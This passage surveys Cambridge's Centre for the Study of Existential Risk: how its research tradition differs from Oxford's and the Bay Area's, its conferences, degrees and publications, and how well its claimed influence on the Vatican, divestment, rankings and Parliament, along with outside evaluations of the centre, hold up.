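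According to Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, Beard sees hope as distinct from optimism and growing out of the courage to face problems, the curiosity to understand them and the compassion to work on them with others. Beard is wary of heroes who try to save the world by themselves, and ends with Desmond Tutu's account of ubuntu, an African idea that stresses belonging and relationships. Cherry, an Anglican priest, agrees with Beard that the forces threatening humanity as a whole are already harming the most vulnerable people.

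If Beard is right about those forces, work for justice could also reduce existential risk. The link is plausible for climate change, where richer people cause more emissions and poorer people have less protection. It is weaker for other dangers. An asteroid could hit a perfectly fair society, and a well-meaning company could build a misaligned AI.

### The three traditions compared

The table describes tendencies, and each place has exceptions.

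| | Cambridge (CSER) | Oxford (mainly FHI) | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Several in use, often including any collapse of civilisation | Loss of humanity's long-term potential | Usually extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI |
| Methods | Expert panels, case studies, history and policy analysis | Philosophy, probability and decision theory | Experiments on AI models, and mathematics |
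| Use of probabilities | Often sceptical of single figures | Used to rank dangers | Personal estimates of AI risk and of when advanced AI will arrive |
| Priorities | Many hazards, and the weaknesses they share | AI and engineered pandemics first | Misaligned AI |
| Publication | Peer-reviewed papers and advice to governments | Papers, working papers and popular books | Online forums, preprints and technical reports |
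| Ethics | No common theory, with more attention to justice and consent | Strong influence from utilitarianism and longtermism | Often similar to Oxford's, though people who expect dangerous AI soon can appeal to present lives alone |

The difference in definition can change which project looks better. Suppose a donor can pay for AI research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, or for a food reserve that would save 100 million people in a nuclear winter with a 1% chance of happening. If the donor counts only people alive today, the AI research saves 8,000 lives in expectation and the food reserve saves a million. If the donor also counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people, the AI research saves 10 billion lives in expectation, far more than the food reserve.

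That result assumes that the food reserve does nothing for humanity's long-term survival. If it also lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, by preventing wars over the remaining food, it would be better than the AI research whether or not future people are counted, though only slightly if they are. Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands history well enough to tell which catastrophes would change humanity's long-term future. Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts, and better research on recovery from disasters could reduce it.

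CSER's researchers have not rejected probabilities altogether. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, compared ways of estimating them and suggested improvements. A later CSER paper, *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards*, concluded that no method is best for every purpose. It also found that people in the field often cite figures from poor versions of a method when better ones exist. Martin Rees has put the chance of collapse or extinction by 2100 at one half, which is higher than Ord's estimate, although Rees's includes collapses from which people might recover.

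Maas believes that peer-reviewed work helps make the field credible to policymakers. But review can slow research. AI models may change several times before a journal publishes a paper about one of them, which helps explain why Bay Area researchers put so much online. One commenter on Cremer's post thought that discussion on a good forum was often more rigorous than journal review. That may be true of technical claims that readers can check, but people often read a forum because they share its assumptions.

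### How deep the difference goes

The two universities had close ties from the start. Bostrom helped to lead CSER's bid for European money, and the centres shared a manager for more than a year. Researchers from both wrote the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Whittlestone in Cambridge worked with Prunkl and Cremer in Oxford, and in 2022 Lara Mani was preparing a paper with FHI's Anders Sandberg on whether people should interfere with volcanoes. Tallinn funded both CSER and FHI.

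Some CSER researchers also describe their work in Oxford's terms. Maas called his subject "long-termist AI governance" in his 2022 talk at an effective altruism event in the Bahamas. He said that CSER's staff attended most of the movement's main conferences and supported its work in Cambridge. He still thought the centre's approach was distinct, because it combined many academic disciplines and paid more attention to small failures that spread.

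*Democratising Risk* was written jointly at Oxford and Cambridge. When asked whether she and Kemp hated longtermism, Cremer answered, "We are both longtermists", but added that they were probably not of the techno-utopian kind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was helping to run CSER, criticised their draft. By Cremer's account, he called it polemical and told them to concentrate on one part of the argument and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. An outsider who knew that someone worked at CSER could probably have guessed that they published in journals and studied more than one danger, but not whether they were a longtermist.

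## Conferences, degrees and textbooks: building an academic field

CSER has tried to build an academic field around existential risk, similar to economics, where researchers share journals, methods and university departments despite disagreeing about ethics and politics. In a late-2018 report to its management board, it listed growing "the academic field of existential risk research" among its aims.

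Four informal signs help show when a topic has become a field. Specialist journals let people who know the subject judge one another's work, and shared methods let one researcher check what another has done. Degrees train newcomers, and permanent posts allow some of them to stay. Existential risk studies now has degrees but is much weaker on the other three.

### The Cambridge conferences

CSER has organised a Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk every two years since 2016. The table combines CSER's list of past meetings with notices from the time. Attendance figures are scarce. A guest at the second conference wrote that around 80 people were invited, in the blog post *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018).

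| Date | Place | Theme | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–14 December 2016 | Clare College | AI, environmental damage and bioengineering, with a day for each | Open registration and a call for papers |
| 17–18 April 2018 | Jesus College | Problems that all the field's researchers face | About 80 people, by invitation |
| 16–19 November 2020 | Online | The field's growth since Rees's *Our Final Century* | Limited numbers, by invitation |
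| 19–21 April 2022 | Jesus College and online | Future risks, real catastrophes and global solutions | Anyone could join online |
| 17–18 September 2024 | Central Cambridge | Systemic risk, resilience, understudied hazards, history and international institutions | Ticket holders (sold out) |
| 17–18 September 2026 | Magdalene College | Governance | Ticket holders (£120, or £60 for students) |

The organisers divided the 2016 conference by hazard. For the 2018 conference they chose four problems that arise with any hazard, which Rhodes (2019), in *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, lists as evaluation and impact, evidence, scope and focus, and communication. They invited specialists from other fields who had already faced these problems, including one from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. IIASA's *Cambridge Conference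 on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018* (2018) gives the meeting's final goal as working out how to establish "a new interdisciplinary sub-field".

Later programmes included more on politics and practical planning. In 2020, one session was about global justice and another was about whether it matters who does scientific research. The last day of the 2022 conference was about policy, with talks by the former British minister Oliver Letwin and speakers from the UN's disaster risk office. CSER's *CCCR 2022 booklet* (2022) also lists 24 seven-minute talks, on subjects ranging from the command of nuclear weapons to balanced diets for a world with little sunlight.

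AI took up a third of the conference programme in 2016 but much less in 2024. CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2024* (2024) lists 25 talks in the five main sessions and 30 posters. Two of the talks and eight of the posters have AI in the title. Titles are a rough guide, since a talk on "emerging technologies" may be partly about AI, but a Bay Area organisation would probably not choose such a programme. Speakers also discussed African views of existential risk, Latin America's role in managing it, and Indigenous knowledge.

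### The 2026 meeting on governance

The organisers of CSER's 2026 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk chose the theme "the governance challenges shaping tomorrow's world". C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from Cambridge's data science centre, lists detailed sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and new threats to health. Researchers had until 17 May to propose posters. Four sessions covered climate; new technologies such as AI; nuclear weapons and relations between states; and preparations for the next pandemic. A fifth was open to any other work on existential or catastrophic risk. Anyone with an accepted poster could also give a five-minute talk.

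This plan brings back the 2016 division by hazard and adds nuclear weapons, which had no day of their own then. Separate sessions help specialists in the same field meet, but a climate lawyer and an AI lawyer may never talk to each other. The shared theme could partly make up for that, because both have to ask, for example, how a treaty's members should respond to a state that refuses inspections.

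CSER has also changed how it pays for the conferences. Templeton's grants supported the first three, and the fourth presented the results of a Templeton-funded project. In 2026 the organisers expected participants to cover the full cost of attending, apart from a limited number of bursaries. A conference funded by ticket sales does not depend on one foundation, but a researcher from Nairobi would also have to pay for a flight and a hotel, which cost far more than the £120 ticket listed in the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026).

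Some speakers have returned. Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI, spoke in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and Matt Boyd, who studies New Zealand's ability to survive a nuclear war, spoke in 2022 and 2024. Regular speakers are a sign of a lasting community, though possibly a small one.

### Journals and books

The first conference led to a special issue of the journal *Futures* in 2018, edited by Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science at CSER. Its 15 papers included Avin and colleagues' classification of catastrophes, Liu and colleagues' "boring apocalypses", Kareiva and Carranza's doubts about ecological collapse, and Natalie Jones and colleagues' comparison of institutions that represent future generations. CSER researchers wrote only three of the 15. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), that the research was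 drawing on more disciplines and covering more subjects.

Existential risk studies seems to have no leading journal of its own, and *Futures* publishes all kinds of research about the future. Researchers at Stanford University have published the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* and an earlier volume, but most work from Cambridge appears in the journals of other subjects. Reviewers from those subjects may notice an assumption that everyone in a small field shares, but they may not have the expertise to judge a whole paper. For example, a volcanologist reviewing a paper about cascading failures can check the account of an eruption but may not be able to judge the claims about banks.

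CSER's researchers have also produced two general books, both free to read online. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), edited by SJ Beard, Martin Rees, Catherine Richards and Clarissa Rios Rojas, was written as an introduction. It includes Sabin Roman's survey of theories of collapse and a chapter by Luke Kemp on ecological breakdown. Several other chapters cover subjects from the 2020 conference, such as global justice, natural disasters and the governance of science.

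*An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), edited by Beard and Tom Hobson, mostly collects research papers. It includes work on volcanic pinch points and Cremer and Kemp's critique of the field's founding ideas. But most of its 33 contributors come from what CSER calls the community "in and around" the centre. Together, the two books cover the technical study of misaligned AI much less than systems, governance and ethics.

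### A bibliography built by volunteers and software

Because papers are scattered over so many journals, researchers may not know what others have already found. Gorm Shackelford and colleagues tried to solve this problem by building The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that gains new entries every month. CSER listed their paper on it, *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020), among its highlights that winter.

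In TERRA's first ten months, 51 participants screened 10,001 abstracts for relevance. Shackelford and colleagues used their decisions to train a classifier to predict which newly published papers a person would mark as relevant.

The usefulness of such a program depends on how cautious its operators want to be. If 300 of 10,000 new abstracts are relevant, a program with a low threshold might select 1,500 abstracts, including 285 of the relevant ones. People would have 85% less to read and miss 15 relevant papers. With a high threshold, it might select 250 abstracts, of which 150 are relevant. People would read only 100 irrelevant abstracts instead of 1,215, but they would miss half of the relevant papers.

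Missing papers matter most in a systematic review, which aims to find every relevant study, because one omitted result can change the conclusion. Shackelford and colleagues thought several problems had to be solved before reviewers could use their method for systematic reviews.

A classifier also reproduces the judgement of the people who trained it. If most of them thought of existential risk as AI, pandemics and asteroids, it would tend to miss a paper on soil. And it can only sort papers that a database search finds. Freya Jephcott's account of 16 sick children in Techiman is relevant to how the world might fail to notice a new pandemic, but a search for words such as "extinction" would probably not find it.

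### The master's degree

The first students on the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience began in October 2025. The course takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time, and people can apply with a good degree in any subject. According to the University of Cambridge, the teaching consists of:

- two core modules, Fundamentals of Global Risk and Resilience and Frontiers in Global Risk and Resilience, with 24 hours of classes between them;
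- at least four elective modules of six hours each, on topics that change with the interests of the staff;
- eight hours on futures methodologies, meaning ways of thinking systematically about what might happen;
- ten hours of individual supervision, six of them for the dissertation;
- seminars in which students present their research.

The dissertation, of up to 12,000 words, counts for half of the final mark. Two essays of up to 5,000 words count for 20% each. The seminar presentation and a 2,500-word essay on futures methodologies count for 5% each. A student who scored 40 instead of 70 on the methodologies essay would lose only 1.5 marks overall. That is a small penalty in a field that needs shared methods, though a dissertation can also test whether a student can use them.

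The University of Cambridge says it aims to give students a "toolkit" for understanding and reducing global risk. They learn to interpret research from many disciplines, to understand how policymaking works in practice, and to recognise "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices". They should also be able to evaluate a method from more than one ethical point of view. This fits CSER's pluralism, the view that no single discipline or value system should be the default.

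CSER has revised the course. An earlier outline had two core modules, "A Transdisciplinary Introduction to Existential Risk Studies" and a survey of what causes and multiplies risk, and required only two electives. Students would also have taken part in a foresight exercise and evaluated it. The current description refers to "global risk studies" rather than existential risk. The broader name may appeal more to employers, but it makes the subject harder to distinguish from ordinary disaster research.

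Feder reports that the first group had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds that included mathematics, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and are moving into jobs in finance, the civil service, think tanks and elsewhere. Applications to start the course in October 2027 opened on 9 September 2026 and close on 8 December.

### The PhD

CSER will admit its first students to a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience in October 2027, with further entry dates in January and April 2028. Full-time students have three to four years to finish, and part-time students have up to seven. The University of Cambridge describes the degree as entirely research, so lectures are optional. The centre does expect students to attend its weekly seminar and present their work every year.

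Each student has a principal supervisor and at least one adviser. At the end of the first year, full-time students submit a thesis plan and 10,000 words of writing for review, then answer questions from two assessors. The final thesis can be up to 80,000 words.

Short contracts could make supervision difficult. CSER has offered three-year terms, and an assistant professor who started one in 2026 would reach the end of it in 2029, at least a year before a full-time student who began in October 2027 would normally finish.

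Few other universities offer anything comparable. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory, which teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and has had more than 100 students on its summer programme since 2022. The laboratory plans to offer a degree eventually, and Holz told Feder that the ultimate goal is "to create a new discipline". If the core modules of a second university's degree had little in common with Cambridge's, there would be little sign of an agreed body of knowledge.

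### Shared methods and permanent posts

CSER's researchers repeatedly use methods such as horizon scans and scenario exercises, but almost all of these come from elsewhere, as is normal in a young field. The larger difficulty is that researchers have no agreed way to settle disputes. Two chemists who disagree about a compound can both analyse a sample, but people who disagree about the risk from AI may not even accept the same kinds of evidence. In *Conference report CCCR2018*, Beard and Rhodes refer to a developing "science" of existential risk, with the word in quotation marks.

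The field's boundary is also unsettled. One of the 2024 talks, on floods in the Himalayas, would belong if it taught something about disasters that spread, but it could equally have been given at a conference on water. In March 2024 CSER's staff and collaborators signed a statement of principles for what CSER (2024) calls "Catastrophic and Existential Risk Studies". Such a statement can record what people in a field value, but they can't use it to decide which risk estimate to believe.

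Permanent posts in the field are scarcer than conferences, degrees or textbooks. Two CSER researchers found secure posts in their original disciplines. Currie left in 2018 for a lectureship in philosophy at Exeter, and Julius Weitzdörfer, who worked on disaster law, became a professor of East Asian law at Hagen in Germany. The Rees Feinberg professorship could be Cambridge's first permanent chair in existential risk, but it seems to have no holder yet.

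### Three waves

Beard and Émile Torres give a history of the field in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020). They trace worries about human extinction back to the nineteenth century but date the field itself to the early 2000s, when Bostrom and others defined existential risk formally. They then describe three waves of research:

1. The first grew out of transhumanism and hopes of a technological utopia.
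2. The second came from longtermism and the effective altruism movement.
3. The third developed through contact with other subjects, such as disaster studies, environmental science and public policy.

CSER's conferences fit the third wave well. In 2024, Mami Mizutori, the former head of the UN's disaster risk office, gave the keynote, and a specialist from the African Union's development agency co-chaired a session.

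But the groups overlapped more than the word "wave" suggests. Rees's *Our Final Century* appeared in 2003, during the first wave, and owed little to transhumanism. The first Cambridge conference already included a whole day on climate and biodiversity. Longtermists are still active, and donors linked to effective altruism still pay for much of the research on AI. Beard works at the centre that best represents the third wave, so a historian elsewhere might give that wave less importance.

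### What a discipline might cost

Becoming a discipline could make researchers more cautious about new ideas. In *Existential risk, creativity & well-adapted science* (2019), Currie made a version of this argument, saying that research on unprecedented dangers requires exploring unfamiliar ideas but modern science gives researchers little incentive to do so. A doctoral student who wants a good reference and a job has reason to choose a topic examiners already recognise. Twenty students could each earn a degree by refining the same classification of catastrophes without any of them noticing a danger it leaves out.

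The organisers of the 2024 conference acknowledged that outsiders sometimes think the field looks at only a few hazards, and asked for work on neglected ones, such as pollution and antibiotic resistance. An open call helps, but established members of the field usually choose among the submissions.

Career incentives can also pull researchers away from safety work. Suppose someone with 18 months left on a contract could either write two journal papers or help a health ministry rewrite its pandemic plan. The plan might save more lives, but the papers would probably help more in getting the next job, especially if the ministry kept the plan secret. A university can reduce this conflict by counting policy work when hiring, though outsiders find such work harder to judge than a published paper.

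An academic field loses people if it can't offer them careers. Currie and Weitzdörfer took their experience of existential risk to departments that had hired them for other work. This is less of a problem for a master's course than for a PhD, because most master's graduates will never need an academic job. If the MPhil keeps admitting about 30 students a year, it will produce about 300 graduates in a decade, many times the number of academic posts CSER is ever likely to have.

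## Evidence of influence and outside assessments

Papers, conferences and graduates show that a centre is active, but having more of them does not necessarily make anyone safer. Evidence that CSER has made a difference falls into four levels, each harder to establish than the one before.

| Level | What would count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Papers, conferences, trained students | Nobody may use them. |
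| Attention | Invitations to advise, citations in official reports, press coverage | Officials can listen and change nothing. |
| Policy change | A law, budget or rule that would have been weaker, later or absent without CSER | Several groups usually pushed for the same change. |
| Reduced risk | A catastrophe that becomes less likely or less deadly | Nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. |

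Most of the evidence about CSER belongs to the first two levels. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which paid for the director's post, listed 24 publications in 2022, a conference, worldwide press coverage, and advice to the UN and several governments.

Showing that advice changed a policy requires estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose a minister had a 60% chance of publishing a plan, and a researcher's advice raised it to 70%. If the plan appears, the researcher can truthfully claim to have contributed, but there is a six-in-seven chance that it would have appeared without her.

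The fullest account of CSER's influence is the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk: Building a Field and Influencing Policy*, a case study for the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF). The REF grades British universities' research and affects their public funding, so Cambridge had a reason to make the strongest case it could. Six of the 12 items of supporting evidence are testimonials. The evidence that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's white paper on AI is a copy of the advice CSER sent, which shows what CSER wanted but not what the Commission would have written without it.

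The case study also credits the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with OpenAI's decision, a year later, to delay publishing some results. But three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, so the idea may have come from the company's own staff.

### The Vatican workshops and the 2015 encyclical

CSER says that workshops it co-organised at the Vatican "fed into" *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's June 2015 encyclical on the environment. An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the Church and one of the highest forms of papal teaching. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the Global Environment* credits a 2014 workshop, but CSER elsewhere credits one in 2015.

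The 2014 workshop has the better claim to have influenced the encyclical. La Croix (2025) calls it the encyclical's main starting point and reports that Partha Dasgupta, the Cambridge economist who chaired CSER, and the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan thought of it over dinner in 2013. But the workshop took place in May 2014, after Francis had begun writing. Activists who met him in November 2013 reported that he was already preparing an encyclical on nature and pollution, Roewe wrote in the National Catholic Reporter, and the Vatican's spokesman confirmed on 24 January 2014 that he had started writing it (Catholic News Agency, 2014).

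It could still have shaped the contents. Peter Raven, a botanist and member of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, told Yeo (2015), in *In-depth*, that the discussions in May prompted the writing "in earnest". According to Cambridge's case study, Dasgupta spoke to the Pope afterwards and urged him to talk about climate change. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography, where Ramanathan works, gives a similar account of Ramanathan, who forgot the message he had rehearsed in Spanish and used English instead, so both men may have spoken to the Pope.

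The case study also credits a Vatican report of April 2015, but this link is weaker because, Yeo found, the encyclical was largely finished by then. Cardinal Peter Turkson had written the first draft, and Francis had spent a week in March completing it. CSER's *Partha Dasgupta authors climate change paper for the Vatican* (2015) names Dasgupta as the report's lead author and Martin Rees as a co-author. The report drew on the Academy's workshops of 2011 and 2014, so some of its content could have reached the encyclical's drafters earlier.

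Other scientists were advising the Vatican too. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer had attended three meetings there since 2010 and supplied findings from the IPCC. *Sustainability, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and the Catholic Church's Ecological Turn* (Tatay-Nieto, 2020) lists 21 earlier events on sustainability that the Academy had organised or sponsored since 1968. None of the scientists Yeo contacted could tell exactly where the Pope had used their advice. Rees said he was sure there were "lots of other influences" he knew nothing about.

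Francis would almost certainly have written an encyclical on the environment without the workshop, and would probably have discussed climate change in it. Dasgupta may well have influenced the passages on economics. CSER's contribution is harder to identify, since it had no researchers in May 2014 and Rees had belonged to the Academy since 1990. *Pursuit of integral ecology* (2016), an account of the meeting in *Science* by Ramanathan and the Academy's chancellor, Sánchez Sorondo, does not mention CSER.

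Maas extends the chain of influence to the Paris Agreement of December 2015. Governments had already scheduled the Paris talks, so this claim would need evidence that at least one government changed its position because of the Pope.

### Cambridge's divestment from fossil fuels

On 1 October 2020 Cambridge announced that its £3.5 billion endowment fund would aim to sell all its direct and indirect investments in fossil fuels by 2030. The same day it published Quigley, Bugden and Odgers's *Divestment* (2020), a report on the advantages and disadvantages of divesting. Ellen Quigley had worked with Anthony Odgers, the university's chief financial officer, since May 2019. The University Council, Cambridge's executive body, had received the report ten days before the announcement. The Council said that it "warmly welcomes" the report in the University of Cambridge's *Council statement on the report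 Divestment*.

This is better evidence than in the Vatican case, because the people who made the decision commissioned the report, read it and thanked its authors. But pressure to divest began before the report. Academics passed a motion in 2017, and more than 200 later signed an open letter for divestment (Varsity, *Why some academics believe divestment is not the solution*). A working group then recommended "considered" divestment, and the Council spent hours on the proposal without reaching a decision (Varsity, *Divestment decision delayed after working group report divides University Council*). Varsity also reported that, while Quigley was preparing her report, the Council acknowledged that it had to "move fast" in responding to a formal motion from the academics.

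Quigley openly acknowledged "great pressure from students and staff members" in *To Divest or to Engage?* (2020), which she wrote with Chambers and Dimson and which appeared eight months before the decision to divest. The divestment report thanks the student campaign Zero Carbon, and CSER credits years of work by students and staff as well as Quigley's own.

Oxford announced its divestment in April 2020, and the MP Caroline Lucas said that more than half of British universities had already done the same, according to Cambridge Climate Justice's *Cambridge University makes historic break with the fossil fuel industry* (2020). Cambridge would probably have followed within a few years. But Harvard and Yale were still refusing to divest, and some Cambridge scientists argued that divestment would not reduce emissions. After one working group had failed to settle the matter, a report that the finance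 chief helped write may have brought the decision forward and made it more complete.

The effect on the climate is less certain. When a university sells shares in an oil company, another investor buys them, and the company can keep drilling. Divestment reduces emissions only if it makes it harder for oil companies to raise money, weakens them politically, or moves money into clean energy that would not otherwise have been funded. The decision also left out the Cambridge colleges, whose separate endowments were worth twice as much as the main fund, according to Bloomberg's *Cambridge University Makes $4.5 Billion Fossil-Fuel Divestment Promise* (2020). It therefore covered about a third of the combined total.

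### Business-school rankings

In January 2019 CSER researchers published *Business School Rankings for the 21st Century*, a report that called for rankings to take account of sustainability. The researchers reasoned that schools teach what rankings reward. Four days later Isabel Berwick announced a "complete review of our methodology" in the *Financial Times*, which publishes one of the best-known rankings.

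The timing suggests influence, but four days is very little time for a newspaper to read a report and decide to rebuild a ranking. Its staff may have seen a draft or already planned the review. Berwick's headline, "As business schools rethink what they do, so must the FT", points to changes in the schools themselves. The year before, the newspaper had also begun to give a small weight to teaching about social responsibility.

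A review was therefore likely even without the report, though the report may have affected how much the review focused on sustainability. Minutes or emails in which the newspaper's staff discussed the report would be much better evidence than the two dates. Even that evidence would not show that the new ranking led managers trained at the schools to make safer decisions.

### Parliament

CSER's strongest claim to have created something new concerns the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. Members of both houses join such informal groups to discuss a shared interest, and the groups have no power to make law.

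A 2018 paper by Natalie Jones and her colleagues on representing future people recommended a parliamentary group for future generations. CSER's researchers then set up the group with MPs and peers, and the centre ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator wrote for Cambridge's case study that "without CSER's research" it would not exist. The coordinator had an interest in pleasing the centre, but the claim is credible because the paper, the researchers who helped set up the group and its first secretariat all came from CSER.

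By 2021 the group had 75 parliamentarians, about 5% of the two houses' combined membership. It had one full-time employee in 2020, at a cost of roughly $40,000. In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) quotes the group's admission that it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy".

Lord Bird, who became co-chair of the group in February 2019, campaigned for a bill to protect future generations, and CSER advised on the drafting. He said his campaign would not have started without the centre. However, Wales had passed a similar law in 2015, so he had a model to copy and might have found advice elsewhere. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

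The group also lobbied the House of Lords to set up a one-year committee on how Britain assesses and prepares for risks, and CSER then gave evidence to the committee. Because of Covid-19, some inquiry was probable even without the lobbying, but the group may have helped to widen it to dangers other than pandemics.

Elsewhere in Parliament, the Lords committee on AI cited the malicious-use report in a footnote, which shows only that the report received attention. Maas also mentions that Britain's AI strategy referred to the risk from AI that does not share human aims, and that researchers met officials up to cabinet level. He warns that such changes are difficult to trace to particular interventions and that FHI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, deserve much of the credit.

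### Sempere's evaluation

Forecaster Nuño Sempere reviewed CSER in June 2021 as part of an experiment in judging longtermist organisations with numbers. He asked how much of the centre's work was highly valuable from a longtermist point of view. He skimmed the past research of the people on its website and sorted them by whether he thought they were "aligned" with that view.

He counted about five aligned researchers, four he was unsure of and 14 he considered "unaligned or unproductive". On those figures, 22% to 39% of the researchers met his standard. He concluded that CSER had a small group of strong researchers but too many others working on things he did not expect to be valuable.

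Sempere labelled this section "unmitigated inside view", meaning it relied on his own judgement, and reported that commenters had called it "almost unfairly subjective". He invited readers to redo the count using their own values. He also warned against basing real decisions on the evaluations, because he had found significant errors in at least three of the ten assessments in an earlier exercise.

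Another weakness of the count is that its "unaligned or unproductive" category groups a prolific volcano researcher with someone who publishes nothing, though a director would treat the two very differently. The count also gives CSER no credit for organisations it helped to start, such as the parliamentary group. Sempere called that group's efforts to build support promising, but he worried about its closeness to CSER.

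Sempere also commented on Maas's 2022 talk that the best of CSER's work seemed at least 100 times as valuable as the worst, some of which he called "essentially dead weight". Maas cautioned that some projects might look more valuable only because he knew them better and had explained them in more detail.

If Sempere was right about the range, choosing well would matter a great deal. Suppose ten projects cost the same, and one is worth 100 units while the others are worth one each. A donor with the budget for one project would get 100 units by funding the best, about 11 by spreading the money evenly across all ten, and one by funding any of the others. But Sempere did not say which projects he had in mind or how he would have identified them in advance.

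### Larks's annual reviews

Larks, a pseudonymous writer, reviewed AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between them. Larks read each organisation's research from the past year, compared it with the budget, and checked how long its money would last. The reviews covered work on risks other than AI only briefly, and Larks warned that this particularly affected CSER and FHI.

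In an early review, Larks described CSER's work as more mainstream than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Larks considered unlikely to succeed but almost irreplaceable. Larks also singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American organisation, for producing so much on a budget about a tenth of the size.

In the review for 2021, Larks agreed with Sempere that many of CSER's researchers were not really focused on longtermist work, but praised individual papers. Larks called Hua and Belfield's study of competition law excellent, but thought its arguments were much less hopeful than its conclusion, because an AI company would find it very hard to persuade a hostile regulator that collusion had brought speculative efficiency gains. Larks had many conflicts of interest that year, could not disclose all of them, and told readers to assume that there might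 be one with any organisation in the review.

The reviews then stopped. In a discussion under Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Larks explained that they had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Later surveys have had other aims. Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* grouped work by research agenda and was not mainly meant to direct donations. CSER has since received a grant from the Future of Life Institute and an endowment from Carl Feinberg, but these gifts show only that the donors were satisfied, perhaps for private reasons.

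### Why the verdicts differ

Larks discussed five papers led by CSER in the review for 2021, when the centre spent about $1.3 million. For a donor who cared only about AI, that could work out to $260,000 a paper. CSER planned to spend the same amount in 2022, or about $54,000 for each of that year's 24 publications. Neither figure is a reliable cost per paper, since the money also paid for conferences and policy advice and Larks did not try to list everything. The nearly fivefold gap comes mostly from which papers are counted, rather than from any judgment of their quality.

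REF panels, made up mainly of academics, grade a case study by the reach and significance of its effects. They do not consider whether the money would have done more good elsewhere, so a workshop at the Vatican and a report on AI can both earn credit. (The REF publishes only a department's overall results, so CSER's own grade is not public.) A donor with £100,000, by contrast, has to choose between organisations, and funding an interesting paper about volcanoes is a poor choice if the same money could have paid for a better one about AI.

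People who put numbers on the choice still disagree. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies emergency foods, had a model that gave about 95% confidence that extra money for its work would do more good than extra money for AI safety. Sempere put his own estimates into the model and got about 50%. Academics who doubt that anyone can estimate such quantities have a reason to prefer a centre that studies many dangers, because it is less likely to have missed the most important one.

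Donors can avoid part of the dispute by funding one line of work, which Maas said CSER could arrange. This helps less if the centre can move its other money. If CSER had already planned to spend £100,000 of flexible funds on AI, a £100,000 gift for AI would let it spend those funds on volcanoes instead, and the donor would in effect have paid for volcano research. The gift adds to AI research only if it pays for something CSER would not otherwise have funded, such as a post it had no money to fill.
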